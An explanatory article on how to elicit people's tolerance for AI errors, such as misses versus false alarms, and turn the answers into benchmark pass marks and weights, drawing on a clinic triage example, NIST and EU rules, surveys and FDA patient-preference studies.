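# Measuring what errors and risks people will accept from AI systems, and using the answers in benchmarks

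## What a tolerance is and why a deployment decision needs one

A tolerance is the highest level of an error or risk that a person will accept from a system in a stated use. The idea applies to any technology that sometimes fails, including AI systems, which overlook tumours on scans, turn down good loan applicants and mark harmless posts as abusive. Whoever deploys such a system accepts a certain number of these errors on behalf of the people who will live with them, whether or not anyone has written the number down. Researchers measure tolerances through elicitation, a defined procedure for asking those people how much error they would accept and what they would give up to have less of it.

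Zero errors is rarely an option. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that trying to remove risk entirely can backfire, because organizations cannot eliminate every failure and may waste scarce resources trying. Reducing one kind of error also usually increases another. For example, many systems that flag things score each case and flag those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the cases that matter but also flags more that do not, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

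The people worth asking are the stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses the system, operates it, is responsible for it or is affected by it. They are usually a wider group than the customers. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a hypothetical company deciding whether to give an AI coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The standard evaluation treats everyone as "the developer", but Mondal and Bhardwaj count five groups with different goals: senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers, and the end users, who may never touch the assistant.

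### Two kinds of error

A hypothetical clinic receives messages from patients through an online portal. Of every 1,000 messages, 50 are urgent and 950 can wait. An AI system reads each message and flags the ones it classes as urgent, so that a nurse opens those first. The system can make two kinds of error. A miss (a false negative) is an urgent message it fails to flag, and a false alarm (a false positive) is a message it flags that could have waited.

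The clinic has three systems to choose from. The table gives their long-run average results per 1,000 messages, which is why system C has 0.5 false alarms.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| False alarms | 190 | 76 | 28.5 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Specificity | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Share of flagged messages that are urgent | 21% | 38% | 61% |
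| Accuracy | 80.9% | 92.1% | 96.6% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. System A flags 49 of the 50 urgent messages, so its sensitivity is 98%. Specificity is the share of the other cases that a system correctly leaves alone, which for A is 760 of 950, or 80%. Neither figure depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are true cases, because each is calculated within only one of the two groups. The raw counts do depend on prevalence. Here it is only 5%, so A's 20% error rate on the 950 ordinary messages produces 190 false alarms, compared with 49 correct flags, and about four out of five of its flags are wrong.

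Real systems can do badly on both kinds of error. Mondal and Bhardwaj, who reviewed 28 deployments of AI, cite 2021 studies of the Epic sepsis model, which many hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had done well in internal validation, but it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of patients. A hospital that could replace such a model with one that made fewer errors of both kinds would not need to know anyone's tolerance. The clinic's choice is harder because, between any two of its three systems, the one that makes fewer errors of one kind makes more of the other.

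Accuracy, the share of all messages that a system handles correctly, counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Few patients would agree that wasting a minute of a nurse's time is as bad as leaving a message about chest pain unread. By accuracy, C comes first with 96.6%, then B with 92.1%, then A with 80.9%. Because so few messages are urgent, false alarms largely determine the score. A program that never flagged anything would score 95%, ahead of both A and B, while missing all 50 urgent messages.

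### The trade-off rate

What the clinic lacks is an exchange rate between the two errors. Call it W, the trade-off rate: the number of extra false alarms that a person will accept to avoid one miss. Someone with W = 10 would put up with 10 more false alarms to prevent one miss, but not 11. Given a value of W, each system has a single cost, in units of false alarms:

cost = W × misses + false alarms

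The best system is the one with the lowest cost. For A the cost is W + 190, for B it is 3W + 76, and for C it is 6W + 28.5. At a few values of W the results are:

| W | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 79 | 34.5 | C |
| 10 | 200 | 106 | 88.5 | C |
| 30 | 220 | 166 | 208.5 | B |
| 100 | 290 | 376 | 628.5 | A |

Comparing neighbouring options shows where the best choice changes. Moving from C to B avoids 3 misses and adds 47.5 false alarms, or about 15.8 per avoided miss. Moving from B to A avoids another 2 misses and adds 114 false alarms, or 57 per avoided miss. A person will accept a move only if this ratio is below their own W. C is therefore best for anyone whose W is below 15.8, B for anyone between 15.8 and 57, and A for anyone above 57.

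The test results give no reason to prefer one of these ranges over another. Three sensible people can agree on every figure in the table and choose three different systems. More testing would make the counts more precise, but it would not determine how many false alarms the clinic should accept to avoid one miss.

Every summary score has a W built into it, so picking a different one doesn't avoid the problem either. Accuracy corresponds to W = 1. Balanced accuracy, another common score, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. B scores highest on it, with 93% against 92.5% for C and 89% for A. Balanced accuracy sets W at 19 here, because the clinic has 19 ordinary messages for every urgent one (950 ÷ 50). An analyst who reports it has chosen an exchange rate without asking anybody, and that rate would change if the mix of messages did.

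Prevalence also affects which system a person should choose. Suppose the same three systems, with the same sensitivity and specificity, go to a clinic where only 10 messages in 1,000 are urgent. There are now fewer misses to avoid and slightly more ordinary messages to flag by mistake, so each avoided miss comes with more false alarms. The switch points rise from 15.8 and 57 to 82.5 and 297. A nurse whose W is 60 at both clinics should choose A at the original clinic and C at the new one. This is one reason to measure W itself rather than ask people which system they prefer, since their answer applies only to the clinic where they gave it.

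The formula leaves out things that can matter. It counts every miss equally, whether it is the first or the sixth, and whether the nurses miss a stroke or an infection, although the harm may differ a great deal. It also assumes that false alarms only waste time. If nurses get so used to false alarms under A that they stop opening flagged messages promptly, A will delay more urgent messages than the 1 in the table. W is still useful, but a W from one setting may not apply in another.

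### Limits and rates of exchange

W describes how much of one thing a person will give up to get another. A tolerance, in the strict sense, is a limit. Someone who will accept no more than 2 misses per 1,000 messages will reject B and C, however few false alarms they produce.

The distinction is easy to overlook when the choice is among A, B and C, because a doctor with W = 60 and a doctor whose limit is 2 misses both choose A. Suppose a vendor then offers a system D, with 3 misses and only 5 false alarms. The doctor with W = 60 switches to D, because its weighted error total is 185, compared with 250 for A. The other doctor stays with A, because D exceeds the limit of 2 misses. Nobody could have predicted this split from a survey that recorded only the doctors' votes for A.

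Limits can also conflict, so that together they rule out every system. If the patients will accept no more than 2 misses and the nurses no more than 100 false alarms, none of the three systems is acceptable to both. Rates, by contrast, always let one compare how bad the systems' errors are overall. Rejecting all three systems may be the right decision, since the clinic can carry on as it does now or wait for a better product, but people who state limits in a questionnaire may not realize that their answers could lead to it.

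A tolerance is different from a preference or a requirement. A preference is a ranking. A patient may prefer system A to B and B to C, and still not want any of them to read their messages. A requirement is a condition that an organization decides a system must meet. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives the example "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". A requirement like that needs a measure and a number before anyone can test it.

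A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the results. In a benchmark, a limit becomes a pass mark, which is a level that a system must reach on one measure, whatever its other scores. A rate of exchange becomes a weight, which is how much one measure counts in a combined score. A clinic could use both. If it set a pass mark of no more than 5 misses, it would drop C and then choose between A and B based on whether W was above or below 57.

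### Who sets the numbers now

At present, the organization that builds or deploys an AI system mostly sets the tolerance. NIST defines risk tolerance as the organization's or AI actor's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", where risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. NIST does not prescribe a level. It expects tolerances to vary between uses and organizations and to change over time. It tells organizations to follow the law and the guidelines of their sector, and says they should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no guidelines exist. NIST is revising the framework that contains this guidance, so these details may change.

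The definition fits best when the organization that pursues the objective also bears the risk. At the clinic, however, patients suffer the consequences of a miss, and nurses deal with the false alarms. If each false alarm takes two minutes to open and close, A uses 380 minutes of nursing time per 1,000 messages, B 152 and C 57. The managers who sign the contract answer for both kinds of error but experience neither directly. In its discussion of measurement, NIST notes that the people a system may harm are not always its direct users.

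NIST's guidance gives users and affected communities a role but little power. Under the NIST core, executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, the organization documents its tolerance, and the risk that remains in a deployed system must stay within it. The organization should have ways of collecting feedback from outsiders. But it consults users and affected communities in its assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the tolerance it has already set helps determine whether it asks the people who might have wanted a stricter one.

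NIST's companion playbook is more concrete. Its *Map* section, which covers understanding a system's context, says organizations should identify a limit, meaning a maximum risk above which they will not deploy the system or will retire it early. They can consider stakeholders' feedback when deciding whether to go ahead, as long as the decision stays independent of anyone's vested financial or reputational interests. They should also document trade-offs between desirable characteristics when these arise, which is useful but does not by itself give them a W.

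Benchmarks leave this choice to even fewer people. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) describes developers as setting all the weights in standard benchmarks, even though stakeholders face different risks and tolerate different errors. The paper is theoretical and reports no survey of how benchmark developers work. Still, the clinic example supports the basic point, since whoever decides to rank systems by accuracy also sets W to 1.

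The EU's AI Act goes further than NIST's voluntary guidance, but it does not supply the numbers either. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain listed uses and certain regulated products. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, which incorporates amendments up to July 2026, the residual risk (the risk that remains after measures to manage it) must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The article does not specify who makes this judgement, but in practice it presumably starts with the provider, the company that supplies the system and has to show that it complies.

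Providers must also reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, but this gives them little guidance when a design with fewer misses has more false alarms. They must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Somebody therefore has to write down the pass marks before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick a threshold that the product happens to meet. However, providers don't have to ask patients or nurses what the pass marks should be.

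The European Commission's text of *Article 15* calls for "an appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. Providers must declare the level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13 of the Act, the instructions should also state the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. If the message system counted as high-risk, a provider that declared only C's accuracy of 96.6% would arguably fall short, because the miss rate is surely a relevant metric for such a tool. A clinic that knew the miss rate and the false alarm rate could at least apply its own W. Article 15 also directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, in cooperation with stakeholders, and those benchmarks could use measured tolerances.

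These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason it gives is that the technical standards that would help providers comply are late.

### From answers to a benchmark

To build a benchmark from people's preferences, researchers first ask stakeholders about errors, either directly, by worsening an offer until they refuse it, through repeated choices between systems, or in group deliberation. From the answers they estimate each person's limits and trade-off rates, which together make up a preference profile. Some researchers skip the questions and assume the profiles, or have a language model produce them. Patients, nurses and managers will probably disagree, so someone has to combine their profiles, using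 a rule that can be disputed. The benchmark's designers can then turn the limits into pass marks and the rates into weights.

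## Asking people directly how much error they would accept

The simplest way to learn how much error patients and nurses would accept is to ask them. The clinic could use a questionnaire to ask how important it is that the message system is accurate, how many urgent messages per 1,000 it may miss, or whether a system that misses 3 per 1,000 would be acceptable. The first question produces an importance rating but no error rate, the second produces a limit, and the third shows only whether the person's limit is at least 3. None of these answers gives a trade-off rate, because none of the questions covers the false alarms that fewer misses would bring.

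### Importance ratings

*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) surveyed 300 people in four English-speaking countries. It asked how important it was that their AI tools gave accurate outputs, once for tools they used at work and once for tools in their personal lives, on a scale from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). Of the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1% called accuracy "extremely important" at work, compared with 8.8% in their personal lives. Twenty-nine people gave the top rating only for work and 3 gave it only for personal life, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

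The ratings are much harder to interpret. One person who ticks "extremely important" may want a tool that is never wrong, while another may accept one mistake in 20. The survey didn't define "accuracy", and Besanson and Todeschini acknowledge that respondents probably applied their own meanings, from "no errors at all" to "answers I would trust". They present the study as being about how people trade off accuracy, but the two questions didn't ask respondents to weigh accuracy against anything else. A company could reasonably conclude that its staff want a stricter standard for work tools than for personal ones, but not whether that standard is an error rate of 1% or 5%.

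Rating scales are also prone to ceiling effects, in which answers crowd towards the top and the scale no longer separates people whose views differ. In this survey 95.3% of respondents rated accuracy at work as at least "moderately important", which left the two lowest options almost unused. The crowding was moderate, since most people stopped short of the top rating. It would probably be worse at the clinic if a questionnaire asked about accuracy, privacy, speed and fairness in turn, because patients can rate all of them highly without giving anything up, and few have a reason to call any of them unimportant. A doctor with W = 20 and a doctor with W = 100 could both tick "extremely important" for avoiding misses, although the first should choose system B and the second system A.

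### Stating a maximum error rate

Asking for a number removes some of this vagueness. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a poll that a Copenhagen radiology department held after its new AI system for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays got its first patient wrong. At a morning conference, staff were asked anonymously how often human readers may make mistakes on this task, and then "How often may AI models make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis?" On average, 44 staff accepted an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

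In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knee X-rays, and this AI system had an error rate of 13%. The staff's limit for humans was therefore close to the error rate humans already had, but the AI's error rate was nearly twice the limit they set for it.

The poll is weak evidence for a general rule. It covered one department, where staff knew AI unusually well, and everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their second answer. Lenskjold and colleagues did not record which respondents were radiologists and which were secretaries. They also removed a 45th respondent as an outlier, who would have accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, which narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. A rough reconstruction from the published statistics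 suggests that the gap would then not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

An average is also an awkward basis for a pass mark. The standard deviation of the AI answers was 8.8 points, larger than the average of 6.8%, and no answer could be below zero. Most answers were therefore probably below the average, with a few much higher ones pulling it up. If so, a pass mark of 6.8% would pass systems with error rates that most of the staff had said they would not accept. Reporting the share of people who would accept a given error rate would be more informative.

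A single error rate also has the same flaw as accuracy, since it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At the clinic, a limit of 6.8% would allow 68 errors per 1,000 messages. System C and the program that never flags anything would pass, while A and B, which miss the fewest urgent messages, would fail. So the questionnaire has to ask about misses and false alarms separately.

Even a limit on misses alone may be too coarse, because people who would tolerate some plausible misses may not tolerate as many implausible ones. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an AI system an average rating of 95.0 when it detected everyone, 66.2 when it made plausible misses and 53.0 when it made implausible ones.

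The answers also depend on who decides what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that write up medical consultations. The share of notes flagged as defective ranged from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. Someone who says that 10% of notes may contain errors therefore tells us very little unless they know which standard applies. The knee poll has a similar problem, because experts sometimes disagree about the diagnosis. A better question for the clinic would be how many messages per 1,000 the system may leave unflagged when a senior nurse would have called them urgent.

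### Limits on unfairness

People can also set limits on how unequally a system treats different groups. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people with no AI training to assess a model that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, and analysed the answers of the 26 who judged fairness by the model's outcomes. In sessions of nearly two hours, each participant chose the characteristics that mattered for fairness, such as age or gender, and picked a way of measuring unfairness for each. The researchers then asked each participant, "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" An answer of 0% meant the participant would accept only a perfectly fair result on that measure.

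Participants set strict limits. For age, the most popular measure was counterfactual fairness, which checks whether a decision stays the same when only the applicant's age changes. The average limit on this measure was 6.00% for age and 4.75% for whether the applicant had given a telephone number. For foreign workers, the most popular measure was equalized odds, which compares the groups' chances of approval separately among applicants who deserve good credit and those who do not, and the average limit was 3.20%. By contrast, Luo and colleagues report that AI developers commonly allow a difference of around 10% between groups, and that a legal benchmark allows a deviation of 20%.

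This is reasonable evidence that lay people may want tighter limits than practitioners use, but it doesn't establish how much tighter. Each of those averages comes from only five or six people, and when participants designed their own measures, the limits ranged from 0.5% to 40%. The percentages also describe different things. The legal "20%" benchmark requires one group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other's, while the "10%" standard limits the difference between the two rates to 10 percentage points. A lender that approves 50% of men and 40% of women just meets both. Both standards often apply to demographic parity, which compares overall approval rates, but no participant chose that measure.

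Such a strict limit can also be hard to test. In a group of 20 applicants, a single decision changes the approval rate by 5 percentage points, so checking a limit of 3.20% would require a much larger group. And when participants answered the question about tolerance, those who asked for 3% instead of 10% did not have to accept a less accurate model or fewer loans in return.

### How safe automated vehicles must be

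An accept-or-reject question spares people from having to invent a number. The researcher describes a system with a certain level of risk and asks whether they would use it. One answer from one person reveals little, but if the level varies, the share who accept at each level forms a curve. (Worsening the offer step by step until a particular person refuses locates that person's tipping point.)

Researchers have asked many questions of this kind about self-driving vehicles. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a British survey in which 3.7% of respondents would use a vehicle slightly less safe than a competent and careful human driver. The figure rose to 36.8% for a vehicle as safe as that driver, 56.5% for one slightly safer and about 75% for one much safer. The safety level that half of respondents would accept therefore lies between "as safe" and "slightly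 safer", but "slightly safer" could mean 5% fewer crashes or 30% fewer. Some of the remaining quarter may have wanted an even safer vehicle, and others may not want a self-driving vehicle at any level of risk.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked people for a number instead. In a US survey with 1,745 usable responses, half of the respondents gave the minimum level of safety they would require to ride in a self-driving car, and the other half gave the minimum for a human Uber or Lyft driver. They answered on a slider from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

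The slider did not let anyone accept a car that was less safe than average. Shariff and colleagues also suspected that many people misread the scale as a ranking of drivers. In later studies they therefore asked what percentage of US drivers the car would have to be safer than. In the last of these, which had 1,925 online participants, the average requirement was that a self-driving car be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver safer than 68%. These figures are easier to understand but harder to use, because an engineer cannot convert them into an accident rate without knowing how accident risk varies among drivers.

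People may demand so much partly because they overrate their own driving. The median respondent in the first survey believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and respondents who rated themselves more highly demanded more from the car. *Safer than the average human* likewise found that most drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed their own driving to be. But overconfidence can't explain everything, because when Shariff and colleagues told participants about this bias, the participants lowered their ratings of their own driving by about 12 percentile points and demanded less of human drivers, yet their demands of self-driving cars did not detectably change.

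Participants from China and South Korea in the studies behind *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* required self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75–80% less risk. Insurance Journal (2018) had reported the same multiple from an earlier survey. Shariff and colleagues called the demands they found potentially unrealistic, but at least one company has since arguably met the four-to-five-times standard. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research by Waymo, a US operator of driverless taxis, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. That is more than six times as safe on this measure, although the result covers only one company's vehicles in the places where they operate.

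Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) tested the phrase in six workshops with 84 people. Most rejected the average driver as too low a standard. The share who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards, largely because participants had learned that it meant better than average. They still disagreed about how much better. One view was that the phrase should describe the top 5% of drivers, while another participant thought that half of all drivers already qualified.

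The June 2026 consultation nevertheless proposes to keep the standard at "careful and competent". It argues that no one has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher standard could delay vehicles that would make the roads safer. The draft principles turn the phrase into behaviours that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The principles are more practical than the phrase alone, but they do not specify how many crashes would be too many.

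### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

The Danish staff and the American respondents both set stricter limits for machines, and interviews suggest some reasons. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were far more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI system. They found human error understandable, but most expected medical technology to work without mistakes, and they questioned why anyone would introduce it otherwise.

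This pattern is not universal. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, the error rate mattered much more to patients with an eye disease than whether a human or an AI made the decision. Some of the apparent strictness may also have little to do with errors. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) gave applicants choices between hiring systems. Human involvement raised the probability that they would choose a system by 28.5 percentage points when the error rate was 10%, 28.9 points when it was 20%, and 23.9 points when it was 30%. If applicants mainly wanted humans to catch mistakes, we would expect the effect to grow with the error rate. Someone who states a very low error limit for AI may want a person involved, which a more accurate model would not provide.

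There are good arguments for a stricter standard. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, whereas an AI system's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic. Lenskjold and colleagues add that approved medical AI systems are usually "locked", so they do not learn from a mistake as a colleague might. They can also make strange errors that nobody is looking out for.

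The main argument for equal standards is that a missed cancer is just as dangerous whether a person or an AI system misses it. If a hospital used the Danish averages as maximum error rates, it would reject an AI system with 9% errors and keep a human reader with 11%, which would mean 20 more wrong reports for every 1,000 patients. On the roads, a stricter standard for AI could do much more harm. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That estimate depends on people using the cars, and their own survey casts doubt on whether people would. Radiology also has a shortage of staff, and Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI need not always have a lower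 acceptable error rate than people if it maintains reasonable standards and helps relieve the shortage.

The case for holding AI and humans to the same average error rate seems stronger wherever rejecting the AI would leave a less accurate human process in place. The worry about repeated errors is legitimate, but requiring a lower average is a poor way to address it, because a system with only 3% errors could make nearly all of them on the same group of patients. It would be more effective to set a separate limit for the group the system serves worst, and to decide in advance how many errors of the same type should lead the hospital to switch it off.

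### What opinion polls leave out

Large opinion polls reach far more people than a radiology department can, but their results depend heavily on the answer options. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys. In the Pew Research Center's, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, reports no middle category. It found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, a positive share almost four times as large as Pew's. The questions also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the middle option, but either percentage could mislead if quoted without its question. Roser found more negative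 than positive answers in all five surveys, so the direction of opinion is more reliable than the size of the difference.

A question about tolerance has the same weakness. When the Department for Transport asked participants before the British workshops whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark, 44.8% answered "not sure". If the survey had made them choose, support could have been anywhere between 38% and 83%.

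Changes in wording can also make a trend harder to measure. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. But the 2021 question included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so a small part of the change could come from the wording. How a poll recruits its respondents also affects its results. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up for, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Besanson and Todeschini recruited their respondents through Prolific, an online panel that people join themselves, so their percentages may not hold for workers in general.

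People overwhelmingly support safety in the abstract. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans said it was very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI and another 17% said it was somewhat important, so the question has a clear ceiling effect. In the same poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This question includes a trade-off but doesn't specify the size of the slowdown, so someone who would accept a delay of a month gives the same answer as someone who would accept ten years.

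Legislators can use that result as evidence that the public wants somebody to set standards, but it doesn't help an engineer decide whether the clinic's message system can be allowed 1 miss per 1,000 messages or 6, or how many more false alarms the nurses should accept to reduce the misses from 6 to 1.

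## Finding the point at which people stop trading

A researcher can use the threshold technique to learn how many false alarms a nurse would accept in return for fewer misses. The researcher describes a reference option, often what people have now, and an alternative that is better in one respect by a fixed amount, such as having fewer misses. The researcher then makes the alternative worse in another respect, such as by adding false alarms, and asks the respondent to choose again after each step. The tipping point is the step at which the respondent switches back to the reference option.

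At the clinic, the reference could be system B, with 3 misses and 76 false alarms per 1,000 messages. The alternative has only 1 miss, and its false alarms increase:

| False alarms in the alternative | Extra false alarms per miss avoided | Nurse's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0 | Alternative |
| 96 | 10 | Alternative |
| 136 | 30 | Alternative |
| 176 | 50 | System B |

This nurse accepts 30 extra false alarms per avoided miss but refuses 50, so W is between 30 and 50. Smaller steps would narrow the range, but the clinic doesn't need them, because B is the best of its three systems for any W between 15.8 and 57.

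A researcher can also hold the harm fixed and reduce the benefit in steps until the respondent refuses, which gives the smallest benefit for which the respondent would accept the harm. In both versions the respondent only compares two described options, and cannot ask for fewer misses without accepting something worse in exchange. One drawback is that the method changes only one feature at a time, whereas choice experiments vary several. Another is that the answers may depend on where the steps start and end.

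### Maximum acceptable risk

In medicine the harm is usually a risk, such as the chance of a complication. The largest increase in risk that someone will accept for a stated benefit is their maximum acceptable risk. This tolerance depends on the benefit, and we would expect it to fall if the benefit were smaller. *Different diseases, different needs*, for example, used the threshold technique to find the maximum risk that people with certain rare inherited diseases, or their representatives, would accept from gene therapy instead of their current care. The technique is well established but less common than choice experiments. *Risky Business*, a review of 60 studies of trade-offs between benefits and risks, counted 11 that used the threshold technique and 43 that used choice experiments.

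*Means Can Be Deceiving* (Sutphin, Wallace and Reed, 2026) used both a threshold exercise and a choice experiment to ask the same 249 people about devices for reopening narrowed arteries. In the threshold exercise, people accepted an average increase of 13.8 percentage points in the risk of dying within five years, above a baseline of 8%, for a device that made repeat procedures less likely. The average in the choice experiment was 13.0 points. But for 48.2% of respondents the two results differed by more than 2 points, and the order of the exercises also affected the results. The group average therefore seems fairly dependable, but an individual's threshold is only a rough estimate of the risk that person would accept.

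The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has formally accepted such evidence in its reviews of medical devices for a decade. Its *Patient Preference Information* (2016) invited companies to submit studies of how desirable or acceptable patients find the alternatives, and asked that these studies account for both patients' willingness and their unwillingness to accept risks. On 30 March 2026 the agency replaced it with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*. The new guidance covers more decisions, from permission to test a device in people to enforcement after it reaches the market. It is not binding, and companies still don't have to submit any studies.

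According to *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the updated guidance has an appendix on methods that includes the threshold technique. The guidance also describes how the technique contributed to a decision about home dialysis machines. These machines have rare but serious complications, so a caregiver or trained partner had to be present. A manufacturer used the technique to survey 142 patients and found that some would accept the extra risk of dialysing alone, and the FDA extended the machine's approved use accordingly. The FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* gives another example, an implanted pump that drains fluid from the abdomen. Patients who needed repeated drainage said they would tolerate greater risks than doctors had so far observed with the pump.

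In both cases, the device passes if its actual risk is below the maximum acceptable risk. But for the dialysis decision, it was enough that some patients would accept the risk, because the others could keep a caregiver with them. A clinic that installs one message system for everybody can't easily give system A to the patients who want it and system C to the rest, so it would also need to know how many people object.

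The FDA has not often relied on these studies, and Hogan Lovells describes the record as limited despite the new examples. For drugs, the FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026), prepared under an international body that harmonizes drug regulation, is still a draft that the agency marks as not for implementation.

### A worked case: screening for bowel cancer

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) measured tipping points for CT colonography, a scan in which radiologists look for bowel cancers and for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Anyone with a suspicious scan then has a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, so a false positive leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The study was prompted by computer-aided detection, software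 that helps radiologists find more lesions but also produces more false positives, sometimes many more.

The researchers recruited 75 patients over 55 who were attending a London teaching hospital for other reasons, and 50 professionals, including doctors, nurses and radiographers. An interviewer showed each patient a laptop presentation explaining that early detection does not always lead to a cure and that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 case in 500. Participants then chose repeatedly between a "standard" and an "enhanced" scan. For each scan they saw the figures and 5,000 small marks, coloured to show how many people would get each outcome.

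In the cancer questions the standard scan had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The enhanced scan always had a sensitivity of 95%. Since 0.2% of the people screened have cancer, or 10 in 5,000, the enhanced scan finds one extra cancer per 5,000 people. Only its specificity changed from question to question:

| Specificity of the enhanced scan | Drop in percentage points | Extra false positives per extra cancer found |
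|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 250 |
| 80% | 15 | 750 |
| 70% | 25 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 45 | 2,250 |
| 40% | 55 | 2,750 |
| 30% | 65 | 3,250 |
| 20% | 75 | 3,750 |
| 10% | 85 | 4,250 |

Boone and colleagues call this a discrete choice experiment, but it measures a tipping point because only one feature varies. The interviews presented the questions in random order, so participants did not see the offer get steadily worse. A separate set of questions covered polyps, which 25% of people have. In these questions, the enhanced scan raised sensitivity from 80% to 90%, while specificity fell from 85% to as low as 20%.

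Both groups accepted large losses of specificity, but patients accepted far more than professionals did:

| Median answer | Patients | Professionals | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: largest accepted drop in specificity | 85 points | 25 points | 45 points |
| Cancer: extra false positives per extra cancer | 4,250 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| Polyps: largest accepted drop in specificity | 55 points | 15 points | 15 points |
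| Polyps: extra false positives per extra polyp, as published | 22 | 6 | 6 |

The combined medians give the two groups equal weight, which is a choice about whose answers count. The steps are also wide, so a professional who accepted a drop of 25 points and refused one of 45 could have a limit anywhere between 1,250 and 2,250 false positives per cancer. Limits also varied within each group, from 750 to 2,250 for the middle half of the professionals and from 2,750 to beyond the end of the scale for the middle half of the patients.

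Breast screening has also produced a high value. Boone and colleagues cite an earlier study in which women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms to avoid one missed cancer.

### People who accept every offer

A non-trader accepts even the worst offer and so never reaches a tipping point. After this happened in a pilot with 10 volunteers, Boone and colleagues added slides that restated the harms of false positives whenever someone accepted the lowest specificity. In the main study's cancer questions, 16 of the 47 people who were at first unwilling to trade (34%) began trading after seeing the slides, as did 11 of 31 in the polyp questions (35%). That left 30 non-traders for cancer, or 25% of the sample (the published counts differ by one), and 20 for polyps.

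Of the 30 non-traders, 27 were patients. This means 38% of patients refused to trade, compared with 6% of professionals. Non-traders were also older and had less formal education than traders. Some may sincerely believe that no number of unnecessary colonoscopies outweighs a missed cancer. Others may have followed a simple rule, such as always choosing the scan that finds more cancers, or may not have understood what a false positive involves. Responses to the slides suggest that about a third of those who first refused to trade hadn't settled on their answer. However, the slides could move people in only one direction, because nobody who refused the enhanced scan early on saw a slide about the consequences of missing a cancer.

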